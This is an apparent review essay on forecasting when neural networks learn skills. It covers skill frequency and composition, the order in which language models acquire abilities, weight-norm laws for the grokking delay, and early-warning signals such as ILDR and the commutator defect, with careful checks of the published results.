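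They explain it with a simplified model in which each skill is a direction in the space of weights, at right angles to all the others. Plain gradient descent adds the gradients of the common and rare skills, so each skill advances at a rate set by its own frequency, and the 1/*p* rule holds. Sign descent, a simple relative of Adam, changes every weight by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to set the direction of the change, up or down. While the common skill has a much larger gradient, it determines the direction for nearly every weight, and the rare skill barely advances. Once the network has learned the common skill, that gradient vanishes and the rare skill advances at full speed. Under sign descent, a very rare skill therefore takes twice as long to learn as a common one, no matter how rare it is. Adam's behavior falls between those of gradient descent and sign descent.

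Liu and colleagues condense this into an equation for *u*, the part of a skill that the network still has to learn:

*u*ᵢ′ = −*c* *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / (Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*u*ⱼ + *N*₀)

The skills share a fixed amount of movement, *c*, in proportion to their gradients, and *N*₀ represents movement lost to noise. Therefore, *u* to the power 1/*p* is the same for all skills at any given time. When 5% of a common skill is left to learn, 74% of a skill ten times rarer is still left.

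With no noise, the common skill reaches 95% at time 1.21/*c* and the rare one at 1.95/*c*, 1.6 times as long. With *N*₀ = 0.1 (and frequencies that sum to 1), the ratio is 3.4, and it approaches ten as *N*₀ grows. Liu and colleagues found that *N*₀ increases with the learning rate and gradient noise, and decreases with batch size. A skill that is ten times rarer can therefore take from 1.6 to nearly ten times as long to learn, depending on settings unrelated to the data.

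Another experiment used the 500 parity subtasks again. If the network learned skills strictly one after another, each in the same time, it would finish learning the hundredth after 100 times as much training as the first. Under the 1/*p* rule with α = 0.4, it would need 630 times as much. With the best-performing Adam settings, the total loss fell at a rate between those that the two rules imply. Neither rule correctly predicts when a network trained with Adam will learn each skill, and language models are typically trained with Adam or a close variant.

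The order of learning is less sensitive to the optimizer, since the more common skill comes first in every version of the model. The preprint *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured how closely the order follows frequency for 64 equally complex skills, each a parity of two bits. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, so the more frequent parities were generally learned earlier, with exceptions. Some exceptions are expected, because far down a power law neighboring skills differ in frequency by only a few percent and chance can easily swap their order. Averaging also obscured how abruptly individual parities were learned, since the drop in the total loss was almost 23 times as wide as the typical drop on a single parity.

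### Skills built from other skills

Skills that appear equally often in the data can still be learned at different times. Liu and colleagues trained a network to output three parities on every example: bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and bits 1 to 4 together. The network learned the four-bit parity right after the two shorter ones. To test whether this was only because longer parities are harder, they replaced the four-bit parity with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as long but can't reuse the other two answers. The network took much longer to learn this version. All of these parities appeared equally often, so frequency explains neither the order of learning nor the difference between the two four-bit versions.

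The equation for *u* can reproduce these curves only with adjustments after the fact. For the unrelated four-bit parity, Liu and colleagues set the frequency to 0.0045, although the true value was 1, then raised it to 0.08 after 2,000 steps to match the later part of the curve. The fitted "frequency" also reflects the difficulty of the task, which changes during training.

Minniti and colleagues treat difficulty separately from frequency. In their theory, the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is how often the skill appears in the data and κ, the conditional complexity, is how hard it is to learn given the skills the network already has. They define κ as the distance the weights have to travel divided by how strongly each relevant example pushes them in the right direction. Learning a component skill can lower κ for every skill that uses it. This limits the theory's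 use for forecasting, because nobody has a way to measure κ before training, and a formula with a free constant for each skill can fit any set of onset times.

They used the theory to explain a change in the order of learning. In one experiment, a "parent" task is a parity and a "child" task combines the parent's answer with a second parity. When the data contained 1.1 times as many child questions as parent questions, the network learned the parents first. When it contained five times as many, the network learned most of the children first, apparently without going through the parents. A network can therefore learn a composed skill before its components if the skill is common enough in the data, so a list of components isn't enough to predict the order either.

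Another of their experiments used 32 tasks that each combine a private parity with one shared by all 32. On the task they highlight, the loss fell to an intermediate plateau when the network learned the private parity and reached its final level only when it learned the shared one. Frequency alone would predict that the network learns the shared parity first, since all 32 tasks need it. The highlighted task's own frequency is the wrong number for predicting its last drop, because that drop depended on a component shared with the other 31 tasks.

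### The order in which language models learn

In the parity experiments, researchers choose the skills and how often each one appears in the data. They have no predefined set of skills or frequencies for language models, but if skill frequency and composition also drive learning there, different models trained on similar text should learn skills in a similar order.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such an order in ten models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 91 tasks, of which 53 are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine several operations, such as putting a verb into its *-ing* form and then into uppercase. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model and defined the onset as the first checkpoint to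 reach 80% accuracy.

The models learned the abilities in similar orders, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation, with the harder and composed tasks mostly at the end. The training step at which each ability appeared varied much more, so a forecaster could use an earlier model's order to guess which ability comes next, but not when.

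The size of the correlation depends on how onset is defined. When Liu and colleagues defined it as a fixed fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They suggest that a weak model can reach half its maximum early without doing the task well, which is a fair reason to prefer the fixed threshold. But under the fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learned tie for last place, so if two models fail at the same hard tasks, their onset times for those tasks appear to match.

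In 54 of 76 cases, the composed task emerged no earlier than either of its component tasks. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. Those three all involved picking out a word's first letter.

These results are consistent with the idea that frequency determines the order, but they don't test it, because Liu and colleagues did not measure how often any of the skills is useful in the training data. The orders for two of the models, Amber and Crystal, correlate at 0.87 even though Amber trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture oriented toward code, which raises some doubt about the idea. The relative frequencies of these simple skills may be similar in both mixtures, or difficulty and composition may matter more than frequency. We would need frequency counts for both datasets to tell which explanation is right.

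Liu and colleagues also predicted the accuracy curves of held-out composed tasks. They computed a vector for each task from the model's internal activations, then estimated each held-out task's curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. This method is useful for estimating a curve that nobody measured, but it cannot predict a transition in advance. The estimate for a given step uses the other tasks' accuracy at that same step, and computing a task's vector requires prompts that the model already answers correctly.

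### Counting a skill

Michaud and colleagues point out that one could forecast a future capability by estimating how often it would help prediction in the training data. Counting how often a phrase occurs doesn't measure this, because many occurrences are predictable without the skill. The direct method is to compare the losses of a model that has the skill and one that lacks it on each example, but before the transition, no model with the skill may exist yet. A smaller or older model that already has the skill might serve.

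The count also depends on how broadly a skill is defined. The test of capitals by Liu and colleagues covers 184 countries. If the model learns each capital as a separate fact, accuracy reaches 50% when it knows 92 of them, and the relevant frequency is that of a country of about median frequency. If the bottleneck is a general mechanism for looking up facts about countries, the relevant frequency is that of all 184 countries combined. Even if every country were equally common, these two frequencies would differ by a factor of 184, and so would the onsets predicted by the 1/*p* rule. Facts are comparatively easy to count because a program can search for sentences that mention both the country and its capital. It is much less clear what to search for when the skill is multi-step arithmetic.

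A task may also need several skills at once. Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size and found that it usually improved at several sizes, with a single sharp drop for only some tokens. In their theory, this means most tokens depend on more than one skill, so the frequency of any one skill isn't enough to predict when the transition will occur. They concede that learning may instead be gradual, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

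Liu and colleagues write in *Physics of Skill Learning* that they do not know how to split language modeling into skills, let alone count them. They used loss as a substitute for frequency, reasoning that the tokens with the highest loss at a given step probably need the rarest skills. They gave these tokens more weight while training the language model GPT-2 small. This sped up learning most when they did it for only the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps, and doing it for longer reduced the benefit or even slowed training. Their explanation is that some tokens are noise and keep a high loss however long the model trains, so a high loss does not always indicate a rare skill.

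Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate how often skills appear in real text by grouping tokens with similar gradients. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that their theory predicts from how loss changes with model size. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible. That uncertainty is large for predicting when a transition will occur, because under the 1/*p* rule a change of 0.2 in the exponent changes the predicted wait for the thousandth skill, relative to the first, by a factor of four.

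## Predicting the grokking delay from the weight norm

Skill frequency can't predict when a network will gain an ability that it still lacks after fitting all of its training data. Such a delay occurs in grokking, which Power and colleagues documented in 2022. A network trains on a small, fixed set of examples until it gets nearly all of them right, continues to fail on unseen examples for a long time, and then abruptly generalizes.

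The standard task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. It trains on about half of the 9,409 possible pairs and is tested on the rest. It can memorize the training pairs, which doesn't help with the others, or learn a rule that works for all of them. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with ten random seeds. On average, training accuracy reached 99% at step 840 and test accuracy at step 1,840, so the grokking delay, the number of steps between the two, was about 1,000.

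Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step, is the main candidate for what keeps changing the weights after the training loss is close to zero. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argued that generalization depends on the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. On this account, a memorizing solution has a larger norm than a general one, so weight decay shrinks the weights until the network generalizes. The delay would then be the time the norm takes to shrink, which one can calculate.

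### A formula for the delay

Truong and colleagues did the calculation in March 2026, in the first of three preprints by overlapping teams, none of them peer reviewed. Write V for the square of the weight norm, V_mem for its value when the network has memorized the training set, and V_post for its value after generalization. Their law is

grokking delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(V_mem / V_post)

where γ is the fraction by which V shrinks per step. The argument has four steps:

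1. Once the network has memorized the training set, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so weight decay is the main force on the weights.
2. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. V therefore shrinks exponentially, and after *t* steps it is V_mem × e^(−γ*t*).
3. The network generalizes when V has fallen to V_post.
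4. Setting V_mem × e^(−γ*t*) equal to V_post and solving for *t* gives the delay.

The law gives only the delay's order of magnitude, and γ has to be determined partly by experiment. If weight decay alone changed the weights, V would shrink by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, because each weight shrinks by a fraction ηλ and V is a sum of squares. Truong and colleagues use ηλ as the rate in their proof for plain gradient descent and argue that AdamW, the optimizer in their main experiments, shrinks V at least as fast. With ηλ = 0.001, they measured a γ of about 0.0014.

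The derivation assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near the memorized solution, that V_mem is larger than V_post, and that the optimizer can memorize the data. Plain gradient descent failed the last condition because, with the same settings, weight decay drove the weights almost to zero before the network had learned anything.

Step 3 is the weakest. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor makes a network less confident but mostly leaves its answers unchanged, so the weights also have to change direction. A follow-up paper, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, May 2026), reports that by the time the network generalized, the weights had turned about 47° from their direction at memorization. The March formula has no term for this turn.

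### How well the formula fits

In the March experiments on different moduli, the ratio V_mem / V_post ranged from 7.5 for addition modulo 127 to 28.5 for addition modulo 53. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the formula gives these delays in steps:

| | Modulo 127 (ratio 7.5) | Modulo 53 (ratio 28.5) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.001, the rate in the proof | 2,015 | 3,350 |
| γ = 0.00145, the fitted rate | 1,390 | 2,310 |
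| γ = 0.002, pure weight decay | 1,007 | 1,675 |
| Measured delay | 585 | 2,086 |

No value of γ fits both columns, because changing γ multiplies both predictions by the same factor. The second prediction is always 1.66 times the first, but the measured delays differ by a factor of 3.6. (Truong and colleagues list predictions of 1,004 and 1,679 steps for these two cases and describe them as using the fitted rate, but these values match a rate of 0.002.) Across all 49 runs in this experiment, predicted and measured delays have a correlation of 0.91, so the formula mostly orders the runs correctly, but it gets the size of the differences wrong.

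The full set of tests covers 293 runs, and several of the other comparisons have the same problem:

- **Learning rate.** Cutting η by a factor of 20 should make the wait about 20 times as long, but the time to generalization rose from 840 steps to 100,350, a factor of 119. The norms may have changed too, but the logarithm of their ratio would have had to grow sixfold to make up the difference.
- **Weight decay.** Between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the formula gives an 8.5-fold increase in the delay, and the reported averages imply about twelvefold. No run with λ = 0.01 generalized within 15,000 steps, but the formula puts that delay at around 100,000 steps, so those runs simply ended too early to test it.
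- **Multiplication.** When the task was multiplication modulo 97 instead of addition, the delay was 3.5 times as long. The measured norms and shrinkage rates predict an increase of only about 12%.
- **Sparse parity.** The network had to compute the parity of three relevant bits among 20 to 40. In all 15 runs, the norm was higher at the end than at memorization and there was no delay, as the theory requires.

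The evidence therefore supports a connection between the norm gap and the existence of a delay, and the direction in which the settings change the delay, but it doesn't support using the formula to calculate the delay from the norms.

### A forecast at the moment of memorization

To forecast the delay with the formula, one needs an estimate of V_post before the network generalizes. Truong and colleagues propose recording V for 50 to 100 steps after memorization, fitting an exponential decay curve, and using the value at which the curve levels off as V_post. The same fit gives γ. They suggest training for 1.5 times the predicted delay before giving up.

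This is a long extrapolation. At a rate of 0.0014 per step, V covers only about 13% of the distance to its floor in 100 steps, so the data lie nearly on a straight line, and small errors in the curvature change the estimated floor a lot. The formula also doesn't quite match the fitted curve. A curve of this kind approaches its floor without reaching it, and V is still almost twice the floor at the step the formula predicts.

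Truong and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 34.6% on 60 seeds, all with one configuration. The prediction was too late in 57 of the 60 runs, and always within a factor of two. They don't state whether the scored predictions used the fitted floor or the norm that each run eventually reached. For the first ten seeds, they list predictions computed from the final norm, and these have an average error of about 31%, which is the middle of their reported ten-seed error interval. So at least part of the published score seems to depend on the final norm, which a forecaster would not have had.

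Even with that advantage, the predictions for these ten seeds are worse than a very simple guess. Predicting for each seed the average delay of the other nine gives a mean error of about 13%. The correlation between predicted and measured delay is 0.02, so the formula says nothing useful about which of these seeds will take longer. Seed 49 shows this well. It memorized late, with a much smaller norm than the others, and got the shortest predicted delay of the ten, but its actual delay was exactly average. (All the reported times are multiples of 200 steps, which by itself can shift a delay of 1,000 by up to 20%.)

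The May follow-up gives a better forecast because it no longer needs V_post. Truong and colleagues replaced V_post with V*, the squared norm at which the network generalized in one calibration configuration, and took the shrinkage rate from the same runs. In that configuration, V had fallen to about 21% of V_mem when the network generalized, and it later fell to about 4%. Because the network generalizes well before the norm settles, a formula based on V_post usually predicts generalization too late.

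The mean prediction error was 17.7% on 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, whose delays differed by a factor of up to 41. A version that used V_post had errors of 33% to 37%. Delays vary by about 20% between seeds with the same settings, so an error of 17.7% leaves little room for improvement. Including runs with other moduli and a network without attention raised the mean error to 23.3%, and the error for addition modulo 53 was 67%.

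Most of this accuracy over the 41-fold range probably comes from the learning rate and the weight decay, which are known before training starts, rather than from the norm. The ratio V*/V_mem varied by only about 14% between configurations of the one-layer transformer. If the ratio is nearly constant, so is its logarithm, and the formula reduces to a constant divided by ηλ.

### Holding the norm in place

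The norm can predict the delay without causing it, so testing whether it is a cause requires changing it. In May, Truong and colleagues froze the norm at its memorization value in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others. None of the six generalized within 30,000 steps, whereas three unmodified runs did so within about 4,000. They concluded that the norm has to fall for the network to generalize.

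A longer and finer experiment in June changed that conclusion. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 59. In free training, the network generalized when its weight norm had fallen to about 54.6 (the norm, not its square). That value changed by only 1–2% when the share of pairs used for training rose from 30% to 65%.

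They then repeated the runs with the same initial weights and data. This time, starting at some point between memorization and generalization, they multiplied all weights by a common factor after every step to keep the norm at ρ times 54.6. They used 16 seeds for each setting.

| ρ | Norm held at | Median step of generalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
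| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The network generalized at every norm, so it does not have to cross a threshold at 54.6, and an alarm set at that value would fail in runs where someone holds the norm higher. At ρ = 1.30, every run generalized within 160,000 steps, but none did before step 20,000. The team had earlier stopped such runs at 20,000 steps and mistakenly concluded that a high norm prevents generalization.

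The time to generalization grows roughly as e^(7.5ρ), so holding the norm 10% higher about doubles it. For this modulus, the exponential fits from ρ = 0.85 to 1.25, and the same exponent fits four moduli between 41 and 71. At ρ = 1.30, the time is about 30% shorter than the exponential predicts. It is still unknown whether a much higher norm would prevent generalization altogether.

Two controls support the claim that the weight norm affects when the network generalizes. Holding the norm at ρ = 1.00 left the timing about the same as in free training, so the repeated rescaling itself doesn't slow the network down. Rescaling the weights once and then releasing them changed the timing by no more than about 15%, because the norm soon drifted back. Weight decay can't explain the slow runs either, since no weight decay setting led the network to generalize at norms that high. The evidence is weaker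 for norms below 54.6, where the speed-up was no larger than stronger weight decay would have given.

### Why one law is logarithmic and the other exponential

The March law describes how long a free norm takes to fall. The June law describes how long generalization takes when the norm can't fall. Suppose the norm is 30% above the value at which the network usually generalizes, so that its square is 1.69 times as large. At the March rate of 0.0014 per step, the excess disappears in ln(1.69)/0.0014, or about 375 steps. If the experimenter holds the norm there instead, generalization comes almost 24,000 steps later than at ρ = 1.00. (The rate comes from a different network, so the comparison is rough.)

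The exponential also helps to explain why a logarithmic formula can work. If the network makes very slow progress toward the general solution while its norm is high, most of the delay is the time the norm takes to fall. This explanation is only qualitative, and Truong and colleagues leave deriving the exponent of 7.5 to future work.

The exponential law has a drawback for forecasting, because ρ is relative to a norm measured in runs that have already generalized. However, a forecaster could extrapolate that norm from smaller moduli, since it grew approximately as the modulus to the power 0.38, from 42 at modulus 29 to 67 at modulus 97. The exponent in the exponential law would have to be measured separately for each architecture, since it was 15.5 for a one-layer attention model instead of 7.5.

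### Does the norm cause the timing?

Several groups have found grokking that a falling norm doesn't explain. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha (2024) observed grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm rose, and concluded that the norm is only correlated with grokking. Notsawo and colleagues (2025) produced grokking with regularizers that favor sparse or low-rank weights instead of small ones, and the norm often grew while the network generalized. Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse subnetwork generalizes faster than a dense network with the same norm. Lyle and colleagues (2025) hold that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights.

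The runs with a rising norm contradict the claim that the norm has to fall, and Truong and colleagues no longer defend that claim in general. They now claim that the norm controls the timing where it sets the scale of the network's output. Their results on sparse parity limit the claim further. In June, with a different setup, this task did show grokking, but the norm at generalization changed with the amount of training data, and holding the norm high had no effect beyond that of weaker weight decay.

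Their answer to Lyle and colleagues is stronger, at least for the network they tested. Raising the norm at a fixed learning rate makes each update smaller relative to the weights, so the effective learning rate could in principle explain the clamp results. But going from ρ = 0.85 to 1.30 changed the relative update size by a factor of only about 1.5, while the time to generalization changed by a factor of 19. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened that time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. The effect of relative update size alone would therefore be far too small to explain the clamp results.

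That argument may not apply to networks with LayerNorm. This operation rescales a network's internal activations to a standard size, so the scale of the weights before it has almost no influence on the output. In a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm, the total norm at generalization was no longer stable. Only the norm of the last weight matrix, which converts activations into output scores, stayed within 3–5%, and holding that norm high delayed generalization by at most a factor of two. When Truong and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the strong effect returned, with median times of 718, 6,608 and 73,966 steps at ρ = 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15.

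The May results are hard to fit into this picture. The one-layer transformer in those experiments had LayerNorm, yet none of the three runs with a frozen norm generalized. By the end, their weights had turned only about 13°, compared with the usual 47°. With LayerNorm, a large norm means each update turns the weights less, as the effective-learning-rate account would predict. Varying the learning rate in a network with LayerNorm while the total norm stays frozen would help separate the two explanations.

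Language models normally contain LayerNorm or a similar operation, so their total weight norm probably predicts the grokking delay poorly. The norm of the last weight matrix is a more plausible predictor, but tests so far cover only small networks trained on arithmetic and parity.

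## Predicting grokking from signals early in the run

The weight norm gives only a rough estimate of when a network will generalize, so researchers have searched the loss curve, the network's internal activations and the curvature of the loss for other signals that change before test accuracy does. They usually report how early a signal appears in runs that later generalize. A reliable signal must also be absent from runs that never generalize, but far fewer experiments test this.

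### Oscillations in the loss

Searching for settings at which a network groks takes a lot of compute, because a run that looks stuck may generalize thousands of steps later. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to judge from the first few hundred steps whether a run was worth continuing. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The training loss tended to oscillate in the runs that later generalized. Each step used the whole training set, so the oscillations did not come from the random choice of batches. Notsawo and colleagues attribute them to a loss surface that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so that the weights bounce back and forth along the steep directions while moving slowly along the flat ones.

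To measure the oscillations, they removed the slow trend from the loss curve and took the variance of what remained, which equals the total energy of the remaining Fourier components. They computed this variance over the first 400 steps and compared it with validation accuracy at step 10,000. One of their example runs fitted its training set within 300 steps and generalized at about step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would come thousands of steps before generalization.

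The evidence is a resemblance between two heat maps over learning rate and weight decay, one showing the strength of early oscillations and the other showing final accuracy. Both are high in roughly the same settings, except that large learning rates can increase the oscillations without making the network generalize. Using the score to predict grokking would require choosing a cut-off on some runs and counting its errors on others. The score would also have to predict grokking better than the learning rate and weight decay alone, since these are known before training starts and affect the oscillations.

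The oscillations indicate whether a run will generalize, not when. For the timing, Notsawo and colleagues fitted a separate curve to runs at settings known to work. If *r* is the percentage of all pairs in the training set, generalization on modular addition comes at about step

1.09 × 10¹⁵ × *r*^(−7.73) + 1,443

This gives step 5,600 for 30% of the pairs and step 1,520 for 50%. (The paper defines *r* as a fraction, but the constants only make sense if it is a percentage.) At other settings, the paper proposes stopping a run that has not generalized by 1,000 steps after the predicted step. Its example run trained on 50% of the pairs and generalized at about step 7,000, so this rule would have stopped it near step 2,500. The paper acknowledges that a stopped run might still have generalized later.

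### Structure inside the network

Barak and colleagues (2022) described progress measures for sparse parity, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) described them for grokking. Researchers found most such measures, like the attention pattern in Gopalani and Hu's transformer, only after they knew the final mechanism. Such a measure can help predict the transition in the next run on the same task, but not when a network will acquire an ability that no network has yet acquired.

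Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, a single-author preprint, uses a measure that requires the correct answers but no knowledge of the mechanism. ILDR is short for inter/intra-class distance ratio, where a class consists of all inputs with the same correct answer. Golwala records the activations just before the output layer for held-out inputs, averages them within each class to get its center, and computes

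ILDR = (mean squared distance between class centers) / (mean squared distance of inputs from their own class center)

While the network is only memorizing, held-out inputs with the same answer are scattered and the ratio is low. As the network begins to generalize, these inputs move closer together and the classes move apart, so the ratio rises. The alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

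Golwala trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 with eight seeds. Test accuracy passed 95% between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the ILDR alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps earlier, or 950 on average. An alarm based on a falling weight norm came 450 steps too late on average. Predicting generalization 950 steps after each ILDR alarm gives errors with a standard deviation of 250 steps, compared with about 470 for always predicting the average generalization step. The ILDR alarm therefore gives some information about when each seed will generalize, although both forecasts use averages from the same runs they are tested on.

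In a second set of five runs, the lead varied more, from 200 to 2,000 steps. At 200 steps after the alarm, accuracy was 7% in one of these runs and 99% in another. Golwala concludes that ILDR detects when the structure forms but doesn't predict how long full generalization will take.

The lead also depends on the amount of training data. It was 3,400 steps when the network trained on 20% of the pairs and 500 steps at 30%. At 40% the alarm came 500 steps late, and at 50% it came at the same time as generalization. Golwala attributes this to structure and accuracy improving together when data is plentiful. But the rule needs a baseline from step 3,000 and Golwala evaluated the network every 100 steps, so the alarm could not go off before step 3,100. The last two networks generalized at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so the alarm could not have come before generalization in either one, even if the structure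 had improved first.

ILDR also lacks a comparison with the obvious alternative, a low threshold on test loss or test accuracy. Anyone with held-out inputs and their correct answers can compute these, and they might give similar warning with less computation, since one ILDR evaluation took as long as 25 to 41 training steps. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the network could generalize in every run.

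Golwala showed that changing the training settings after an alarm can make its prediction wrong. Cutting the learning rate tenfold when the alarm went off kept two of three runs from generalizing within 20,000 steps, whereas the unmodified runs took about 5,600. Cutting the weight decay tenfold delayed generalization to about step 16,300. A lead time measured on earlier runs therefore applies only if the settings stay the same after the alarm.

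### Two steps in opposite orders

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, another single-author preprint, uses a signal that needs neither held-out data nor any knowledge of the task. Start from the current weights and take one gradient step on a batch A, then one on a batch B. Go back to the same starting weights and take the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the sizes of the two steps:

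*D* = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η*g*_A‖ · ‖η*g*_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two end points, η is the step size, and *g*_A and *g*_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting weights. If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference and *D* would be zero. On a curved loss surface, the first step changes the gradient for the second. For small steps,

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(*H*_B *g*_A − *H*_A *g*_B)

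where *H*_A and *H*_B are the matrices of second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the loss on each batch. The factor η² cancels in *D*.

The gradients don't cancel, however. If both gradients shrink by half while the curvature stays the same, the distance halves but the product of the step sizes falls to a quarter, so *D* doubles. Gradients usually shrink once a network has fitted its training set, so some of the rise in *D* could be a sign of memorization. But the curvature tends to shrink as well, which lowers *D*. Plotting the gradient norms next to *D* would help settle this.

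The alarm goes off when the median of several measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its early baseline, which is the median of the first three values. Xu tested it on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it takes a string of brackets and outputs the nesting depth at each position. A network counts as having generalized when its test accuracy is at least 98% in three evaluations in a row.

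On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs generalized. The alarm went off before generalization in 11 of those 12, with leads of 800 to 112,000 steps, and never went off in the other. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs generalized, and the listed leads range from 200 to 65,000 steps. The leads were longest at the lowest learning rates, where the alarm went off 3% to 4% of the way to generalization, which Xu describes as more than 95% advance warning.

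An alarm this early can still date the transition if it always comes at the same fraction of the wait. On SCAN, though, generalization came at anywhere from 1.8 to 38 times the step of the alarm, and on Dyck at 1.2 to 44 times. Five of the SCAN runs show the problem:

| Alarm step | Learning rate | Generalization step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 7,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 14,500 |
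| 1,500 | 0.0005 | 4,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.0005 | 16,000 |

A forecaster who knows the learning rate can explain some of these differences, but the last two runs differ only in their seed.

### A fit that breaks its own limits

Xu summarizes the SCAN results with a power law, in which *t* is the step of generalization:

lead = 0.149 × *t*^1.18

The fit has an *R*² of 0.99, and Xu emphasizes that the exponent is above 1, so the lead grows faster than the time to generalization, *t*. This can't continue indefinitely, because the lead can't exceed *t* unless the alarm comes before training starts. The formula predicts a lead longer than *t* when *t* is above about 39,000 steps. The slowest SCAN run generalized at step 115,000 with an actual lead of 112,000 steps, but the formula gives about 139,600, which would put the alarm 24,600 steps before the start of training. The Dyck formula, 0.239 × *t*^1.132,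 has the same problem above about 51,000 steps, and the slowest Dyck run took 68,000.

The high *R*² is also weaker evidence than it seems. The lead is *t* minus the alarm step, and all the SCAN alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while *t* ranged from 1,700 to 115,000. In the slow runs, the lead is therefore almost equal to *t*, whatever the signal measures. If the alarm had gone off at step 1,500 in all 11 runs, a power law fitted to the leads would still have an *R*² of about 0.93 and an exponent of about 1.5. An exponent above 1 means only that the alarm step grows more slowly than *t*.

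One also can't easily invert the formula to predict when a run will generalize. According to the fit, an alarm at step 1,500 could come from a run that generalizes at about step 4,700 or from one that generalizes at about step 29,000.

The published leads depend strongly on the accuracy criterion too. Xu also reports when accuracy first reached 95% for three SCAN runs and three Dyck runs. Using this criterion instead of 98% shortens the average lead from 5,767 steps to 2,033 on SCAN and from 4,733 to 800 on Dyck. Much of the longer lead is time the network spent climbing from 95% to a stable 98%, after it had mostly generalized.

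### Alarms without a transition

Xu trained six control runs without weight decay on the same two tasks and reports no false positives, but that zero is the number of controls that generalized. The false positive count should instead be the number of controls that crossed the alarm threshold, since none of them went on to generalize.

In an earlier preprint, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. Four of them, including addition and multiplication, generalized, and the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. The other two, *a*² + *ab* + *b*² and *a*³ + *ab*, never generalized, yet their defect rose to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, well above the tenfold rise that is part of the alarm rule.

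The defect eventually reached at least 513 times its baseline in every run that generalized and at most 47 times in the runs that did not. A threshold of 100 times baseline would have separated the two groups perfectly, but only in retrospect, because the curves overlap early in training. A higher threshold would also delay the alarm, shortening the lead times given above, which were all measured with the tenfold threshold.

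Xu concludes that a rising defect is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. However, one SCAN run generalized without triggering the alarm, so the alarm as defined can miss a transition. In a sweep over six learning rates, four operations and three seeds, all four operations generalized at every rate, which makes 72 runs if no seed failed. Only 43 runs had a detectable onset of the defect, and all of them were included in the fit for lead times. At the highest learning rates, the defect rose too little or too late to give a warning.

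Xu also tried to raise the defect artificially by pushing the weights in the direction that separates the two end points. This did not speed up generalization on modular arithmetic. On Dyck, one such push roughly halved the time to generalization, from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, and on SCAN it kept the network from generalizing within the available steps. These mixed results suggest that a high defect usually accompanies the approach to generalization but is not enough to cause it. That would also explain why the defect rises in some runs that never generalize.

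*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests another early signal of grokking on five runs that grok and 12 that don't, all from new seeds. The preprint reports both the lead time and the false-alarm rate. The signal can reach high absolute values even in runs that never grok, so the rule requires a sustained rise relative to a baseline. Lower thresholds gave earlier alarms but more false ones. The estimate of the false-alarm rate is rough because it comes from only 12 runs.

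### Howe's grokking benchmark

The largest test of these ideas, in the first half of Howe's preprint, covers 466 runs. Some runs use transformers trained on modular arithmetic, and the others use simple networks trained to classify handwritten digits and set up so that they grok. In many runs, Howe intervened to change how long the network took to generalize, by a factor of up to about 100.

One intervention adds a term to the loss that pulls together the internal representations of inputs that are equivalent for the task. Another holds the weight norm at a chosen value. In a companion preprint, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe used the first method to teach networks only that the order of the two numbers in an addition doesn't matter. This made them generalize 2.7 times as fast (the median over 15 runs), and combining it with a fixed norm made them generalize 17 times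 as fast in five runs. Such interventions are good tests for an alarm because they break the usual link between the weight norm and generalization.

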